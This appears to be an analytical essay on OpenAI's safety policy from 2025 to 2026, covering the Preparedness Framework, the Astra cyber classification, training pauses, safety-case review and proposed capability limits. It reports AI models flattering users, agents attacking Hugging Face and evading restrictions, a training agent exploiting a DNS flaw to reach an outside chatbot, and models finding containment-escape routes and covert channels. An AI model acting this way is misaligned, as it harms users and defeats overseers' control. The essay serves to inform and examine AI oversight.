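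Deciding early also helps because worrying results tend to come when the developer has a nearly finished product and perhaps a launch date. By then, it is easy to find reasons why the test was too strict.

But a trigger covers only dangers that somebody has thought of and can test for. A company has to set it well below the level at which harm would begin, because safeguards take time to build. If the company chose the trigger itself, it can also change it later.

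### Two levels in the Preparedness Framework

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two levels of triggers in each of three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that speeds up AI research. A "High" model significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, such as thousands of deaths. A "Critical" model creates a kind of threat with no ready precedent.

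In biology, a model counts as High if it gives a novice meaningful help in making a known weapon, and Critical if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new one. In cybersecurity, a model can reach High by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, and Critical by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-defended, real-world systems without human help.

A High model needs adequate safeguards before release, but a Critical model also needs them during development. Until OpenAI has specified which safeguards would be adequate for a Critical model, its rule is to "halt further development". The March 2025 statement does not include this option.

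OpenAI's staff decide in advance which scores suggest that a model may have reached a level, but a high score doesn't stop anything automatically. A group of senior staff, the Safety Advisory Group, weighs the scores with all the other evidence and advises OpenAI's leadership, which makes the final decision. A committee of the board oversees the process. The group tries to keep its recommendations "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible".

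Parts of the framework conflict with the critics' reading. OpenAI accepts that it may need significant safeguards against harms that have never happened. It starts work on those safeguards when a model seems likely to reach a capability level, before any formal finding that it has. It also treats a test result as the minimum a model can do, because users may later get more out of the model than testers did.

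The critics have a better case against how OpenAI chooses which dangers get triggers. To get one, a danger must be plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what people could do with the tools of 2021, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. This excludes dangers that nobody can yet measure, however serious. OpenAI put the risk of models deliberately failing tests or undermining their safeguards on a separate research list, which has no High or Critical levels. But if a model is already rated High in another area, OpenAI has to show that the safeguards would withstand such behaviour. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in 2026 combined hacking skill with a willingness to get around restrictions, and OpenAI had a trigger only for the hacking skill.

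### If a rival lowers its safeguards

The framework also lets OpenAI relax its safeguard requirements if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable protection. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened. It must also judge that the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change publicly, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

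The clause makes the most sense for a danger that depends on a few determined people. If they can already get what they want from the rival's model, strict filters on OpenAI's model may inconvenience researchers without stopping an attack.

The clause could still allow a large change. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards block 99% of dangerous requests and the rival's block 80%. OpenAI could lower its own rate to 85% and still be more protective than the rival, but it would then let through 15% of dangerous requests instead of 1%. If harm grows with the number of requests that succeed, that is a meaningful increase in risk, and the clause should forbid it. But OpenAI decides whether the increase is meaningful, and it would be deciding while losing customers to the rival.

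### GPT-4o and ChatGPT agent

On 25 April 2025, ten days after issuing the framework, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model that most ChatGPT users were then using. According to the company's review the following month, the update had done well in automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it early liked it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI had no test for flattery, so these impressions were its only evidence against releasing the update, and it decided to release it on the strength of the other results.

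The new version flattered people and encouraged some users' anger and impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing it after three days and admitted that releasing it had been a mistake.

This decision fits Brundage's description best. OpenAI treated release as the default and wanted stronger evidence than its testers' misgivings before it would wait. Delaying a change in a chatbot's personality by two weeks would have done very little harm, so even a modest chance that the testers were right would have justified it.

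The case is also a fair example of learning by release. OpenAI could withdraw the update quickly because the model ran on its own computers. Afterwards, the company lowered its standard of proof by promising to block launches over problems with a model's behaviour, even if the only evidence was testers' impressions and the measurements looked good. The framework played little part here, since flattery falls far below its definition of severe harm.

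In July 2025 OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, a system that could browse the web and use a computer for its user. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the system could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, but it treated the system as High in biology anyway and turned on the required safeguards. So OpenAI doesn't always wait for overwhelming evidence before it acts. But because it still released the system, the precaution burdened it much less than a long delay would have.

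### An accusation under California law

Fixed triggers also let outsiders accuse a company of ignoring them. In February 2026, Fortune (2026) reported a watchdog group's claim that OpenAI had broken its own safety commitments, and possibly California's new AI safety law, when it released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. Violating the law could bring millions of dollars in fines. OpenAI disputed the claim and said it was confident it had complied.

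The accusation doesn't show that OpenAI did anything wrong, but nobody could have made a similar accusation about the March 2025 statement, because it names no finding that would stop a release. OpenAI might still break a rule in its framework without breaking the law, since it says some of its internal practices go beyond current legal requirements.

### "Cannot rule out"

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical cybersecurity abilities in Astra, a model it hadn't yet released. This was OpenAI's first encounter with the Critical level. It had reached its conclusion the night before, after a few days of tests. Astra had played no part in the attack on Hugging Face.

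"Cannot rule out" is a very low standard of proof for taking precautions. A company that takes precautions unless it is 95% sure a model is below the threshold will act on a 5% chance that the model is above it, while a company that waits for overwhelming evidence might require a 95% chance. OpenAI gave no percentage, but its wording put the burden of proof on whoever wanted to treat Astra as an ordinary model.

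OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) described this as slowing development until the right safeguards were in place, as the framework required.

It is less clear whether OpenAI did all that the framework required. The rule for Critical models was to halt development until OpenAI had specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI wrote new requirements and continued some training and testing of Astra that met them. This was consistent with the rule if the new requirements were adequate for a Critical model, and it was up to OpenAI to judge whether they were. In 2025 the company had also expected to update the framework before any model got this far, but in mid-August 2026 it was still planning to extend the framework.

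### The August pause

On 18 August OpenAI disclosed in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had gone further and paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Reinforcement learning is the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and learns from the scores it gets. OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold while staff ran smaller ones to look for more evidence of alignment.

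OpenAI said it slowed down because of the Hugging Face attack and the early results on Astra. It had already stopped running its most advanced models in research systems where they could execute code or reach the internet, and then decided case by case what could resume. It reported "great cost and delays" to its research and estimated that monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the monitored models.

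OpenAI made these sacrifices on incomplete evidence, which Brundage had doubted it would do. Nobody had shown that the next training run would be dangerous, but OpenAI stopped because it wanted more evidence that its safeguards would work.

### Releasing a Critical model

OpenAI released Astra as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, less than four weeks after the first warning. By then it had classed the model as Critical for cybersecurity. InfoQ's *GPT-6 Astra Is the First Model OpenAI Classifies as Critical for Cybersecurity* (2026) reports that in expert-led tests, Astra found previously unknown flaws in a web browser and in the core of an operating system, and built working attacks on them.

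The framework doesn't forbid releasing such a model if the safeguards are sufficient. According to ITmedia NEWS's *OpenAI、「GPT-6 Astra」を一部組織向けに公開 サイバー能力が初の「Critical」に* (2026), OpenAI limited the released version to defensive uses and planned to release the stronger functions in stages through a programme for defenders. This is staged deployment of a much stronger model than any OpenAI had in 2025.

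The evidence on Astra's alignment was mixed. Pachocki called it significantly better aligned than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. But OpenAI also reported a decline in monitorability, which made his claim harder to check by reading the model's reasoning. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes outside alignment tests by UK AISI and by Apollo Research, a group that studies deception by AI models.

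A critic could reasonably say that OpenAI paused briefly and then kept shipping. The pause did change what the company shipped, but OpenAI both wrote the safeguard requirements and judged that Astra met them.

### The September pause

The second pause began on 20 September. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), an agent in training was working on a task that involved searching for information when it found a flaw in the system that translates internet names into addresses. It used the flaw to send questions to a chatbot outside OpenAI. A monitor detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began looking into it three minutes later. OpenAI stopped the job two and a half hours after that.

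OpenAI then stopped training and testing its most capable models until 1 October, while it investigated and added two independent barriers. Hale (2026) reported in *OpenAI pulls new AI model release following widespread security worries* that the launch of the next model, GPT-6.1, was also likely to be late.

Detection was much faster than in July, when OpenAI learned of the Hugging Face attack days after it began. If this was one of the most severe alerts, which are subject to OpenAI's 30-minute rule, the response was too slow. OpenAI has since built a central control that stops a model's output within 35 seconds of an order. That helps only once somebody gives the order, and most of the two and a half hours may have been spent on something other than switching off the job.

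OpenAI stopped its most important work for over a week after an agent asked a chatbot some questions. The harm was tiny compared with this response, which makes sense only as a precaution against what a stronger model might do with the same flaw.

OpenAI also began looking for such flaws before its agents in training could find them. A company can get evidence of these flaws without releasing anything. *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published in October, reports that OpenAI set its strongest models to attack their own containment. The models found new routes to the internet, ways to escape from isolated machines, and ways to communicate between tasks that should have been separate.

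OpenAI may have had a reason besides safety to slow down that autumn. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, notes that demand for Astra had left OpenAI so short of computing power that it stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200-a-month plan. A company with that kind of shortage may lose less by delaying its next model.

### From pauses to a rule

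OpenAI was changing what it said about the burden of proof while it made these decisions. In *An Alien Mind*, published on 6 September, Pachocki wrote that "scaling AI systems has to be constrained by our confidence in safety". By that standard, a lack of evidence about safety is a reason to wait.

He reached this view from the premise that theory alone isn't enough, which OpenAI had used in 2025 to support learning by releasing models. He writes that nobody has a satisfactory theory of how models will apply their training to new situations, and he calls large training runs experiments whose results sometimes surprise OpenAI. He adds that the company's main way of checking those results, reading models' reasoning, is becoming less reliable. If both theory and measurement are weak, the next large training run is harder to justify.

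He concluded that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed "for much longer". He hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common until there were shared safety standards, which outside auditors, governments or international bodies could enforce. He thought the strongest argument for continuing to train much smarter models quickly was that people will need strong, well-behaved AI to protect them from other AI, but he warned against using this to excuse recklessness.

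Mowshowitz praised Pachocki's essay but pointed out that OpenAI was still directing its research towards AI that can improve itself. Pachocki says the company does this because it sees no other way to stay at the frontier, though he doesn't think the field as a whole should greatly speed up such research. He therefore makes a case for slowing down but also explains why OpenAI won't slow down much on its own.

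### Safety documents before training

On 28 September, during the second pause, OpenAI turned part of this into a procedure. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* says that structured safety documentation "should be required before continuing" any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally the documents would be full safety cases, but OpenAI called that an "aspirational north star" because AI is harder to analyse than aircraft or nuclear plants. The new rule applies to training, so it partly addresses the complaint that AI safety cases start too late.

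In *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, 卜 explains how the review should work. The team that wants to train a model writes the safety argument. Someone from another team looks for flaws in it and writes a dissenting report with a separate estimate of the risk, and the training team has to respond. The argument then goes to senior leaders, including the heads of research and safety and the chief scientist, any one of whom can stop the run. If someone later finds a problem that undermines the argument, such as a new security flaw, OpenAI should be ready to pause every run that depends on that argument.

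The single veto greatly reduces the evidence needed to stop a run. Suppose three reviewers each have an independent 50% chance of noticing a fatal flaw. They would stop the run 50% of the time if a majority were required, but 87.5% of the time if one reviewer were enough. In practice, the reviewers work for the same company and read the same documents, so they will often miss the same things.

OpenAI was still putting these guidelines into practice when it published them. In November, its *Managing frontier AI risk* described a wider system covering a model's progress from research to staff use to public release. A model needs a safety review before moving to the next stage. According to 日本時事新聞's summary, OpenAI will stop training or withhold a model if the evidence is insufficient.

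OpenAI treats the move from research to staff use as a large change in risk because staff versions of a model can reach the internet, the company's internal messages and its source code. It also states that it can't yet rely on alignment alone to prevent harm during research. Research can involve bigger experiments than any customer would run, including one in which 10,000 agents worked on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous problem in mathematics.

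Outsiders have a growing but limited role. In late September the outlet that published 卜's article also reported that OpenAI would let other organisations assess the safety of models during training. Under the September guidelines, auditors should have enough access to check a safety case. But OpenAI's executives hold the vetoes, so an auditor who thinks the evidence is too weak still has to persuade them.

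### The proposal of 30 November

In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, extend the idea to the whole industry. They give human control as a reason both to keep building AI and to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they propose two principles: the limits could rise as safety methods improve and people become more capable, and a developer would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each limit.

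They suggest measuring progress by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. Lower scores are better. A model that gives each correct next word a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10, the same as if it were guessing among ten equally likely words. OpenAI calls perplexity its "closest approximation of model IQ".

Perplexity scores are easy to compare if every company uses the same text, but they don't measure danger directly. Reinforcement learning can make a model much better at hacking without making it better at predicting text, so two models with the same perplexity could need very different safeguards. Altman and Brockman want the first threshold to depend on whether people can still monitor what models do, which is more closely related to safety.

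The four questions about any rule for AI danger show how far OpenAI has moved since 2025.

| Question | *Preparedness Framework*, April 2025 | OpenAI's training guidelines, September 2026 | Proposal for all developers, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must supply the evidence? | Below High, whoever wants a delay; from High upwards, OpenAI | The team that wants to train the model | The developer |
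| Evidence of what? | That safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm | That alignment training, containment and monitoring make the run safe enough | That safeguards are sufficient for the next level of capability |
| How strong? | Enough to satisfy OpenAI's leaders | Enough that no senior reviewer uses a veto | Not specified |
| What happens meanwhile? | Below High, release; at High, no release; at Critical, development may have to stop | Training waits | The developer stays below the threshold |

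### Limits without numbers

The November proposal gives the critics of 2025 much of what they asked for in principle, but it is much weaker as a practical rule. Constantin points out that Altman and Brockman don't specify where the first limit should be, who would check that companies respect it, or what would happen to those that don't. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, a commentary with the same title as OpenAI's, calls the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits.

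That is harsh, but the missing number matters a great deal because the duty to demonstrate safeguards begins at a threshold. Until somebody sets one, no developer has to demonstrate anything. Setting it would also be awkward for OpenAI. If the first threshold depends on whether people can monitor a model, and OpenAI found Astra substantially harder to monitor, its own models may already be close to it.

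Providing the missing judge and penalties is partly a job for governments. On 9 September, OpenAI's head of global affairs wrote in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026) that the company wanted Congress to pass mandatory, capability-based safety requirements and would support state laws in the meantime. That month, Altman made a similar appeal to the UN Security Council for shared standards. OpenAI can't appoint its own regulator, so it is reasonable to ask for one, but it could publish a first threshold for its own models without waiting for Congress.

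### Rivals and the timing of the pauses

OpenAI's main reply is that a careful company that stops alone may fall behind less careful ones that continue. Altman and Brockman say the September pause came "at a real competitive cost". Siddiqui reports that at a staff meeting earlier that month, Altman had discussed a voluntary pause that rivals would join, and that agreement might be difficult.

This affects how much evidence should justify a pause. The earlier threshold of 0.2% was based on a pause that does 1 unit of harm and averts half of a 1,000-unit harm. If one company pauses alone and averts only 2% of the harm because its rivals carry on, the threshold rises to 5%. A shared standard would therefore let each company act on much weaker evidence.

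This doesn't apply equally to every danger. A company that pauses alone can do little about what its rivals build, but it can prevent nearly all the harm its own agents might do during the pause. OpenAI's own agents carried out the Hugging Face attack, so the company didn't need anyone else's agreement to prevent it.

Critics can also object that OpenAI stopped training only after something had gone wrong. This is true of the September pause and partly true of the August one. It isn't true of the decision to treat ChatGPT agent as High, or of the first restrictions on Astra, which OpenAI based on tests. So far, test results have led OpenAI to add safeguards and slow particular work, while its broader halts have followed actual breaches.

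On the same day as the November proposal, Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, Landymore (2026) reports in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*. Amodei wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, and said that no specific security incident had prompted the decision. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help improve later ones. It faces much the same competitors as OpenAI, and it began the delay before there was any shared standard.
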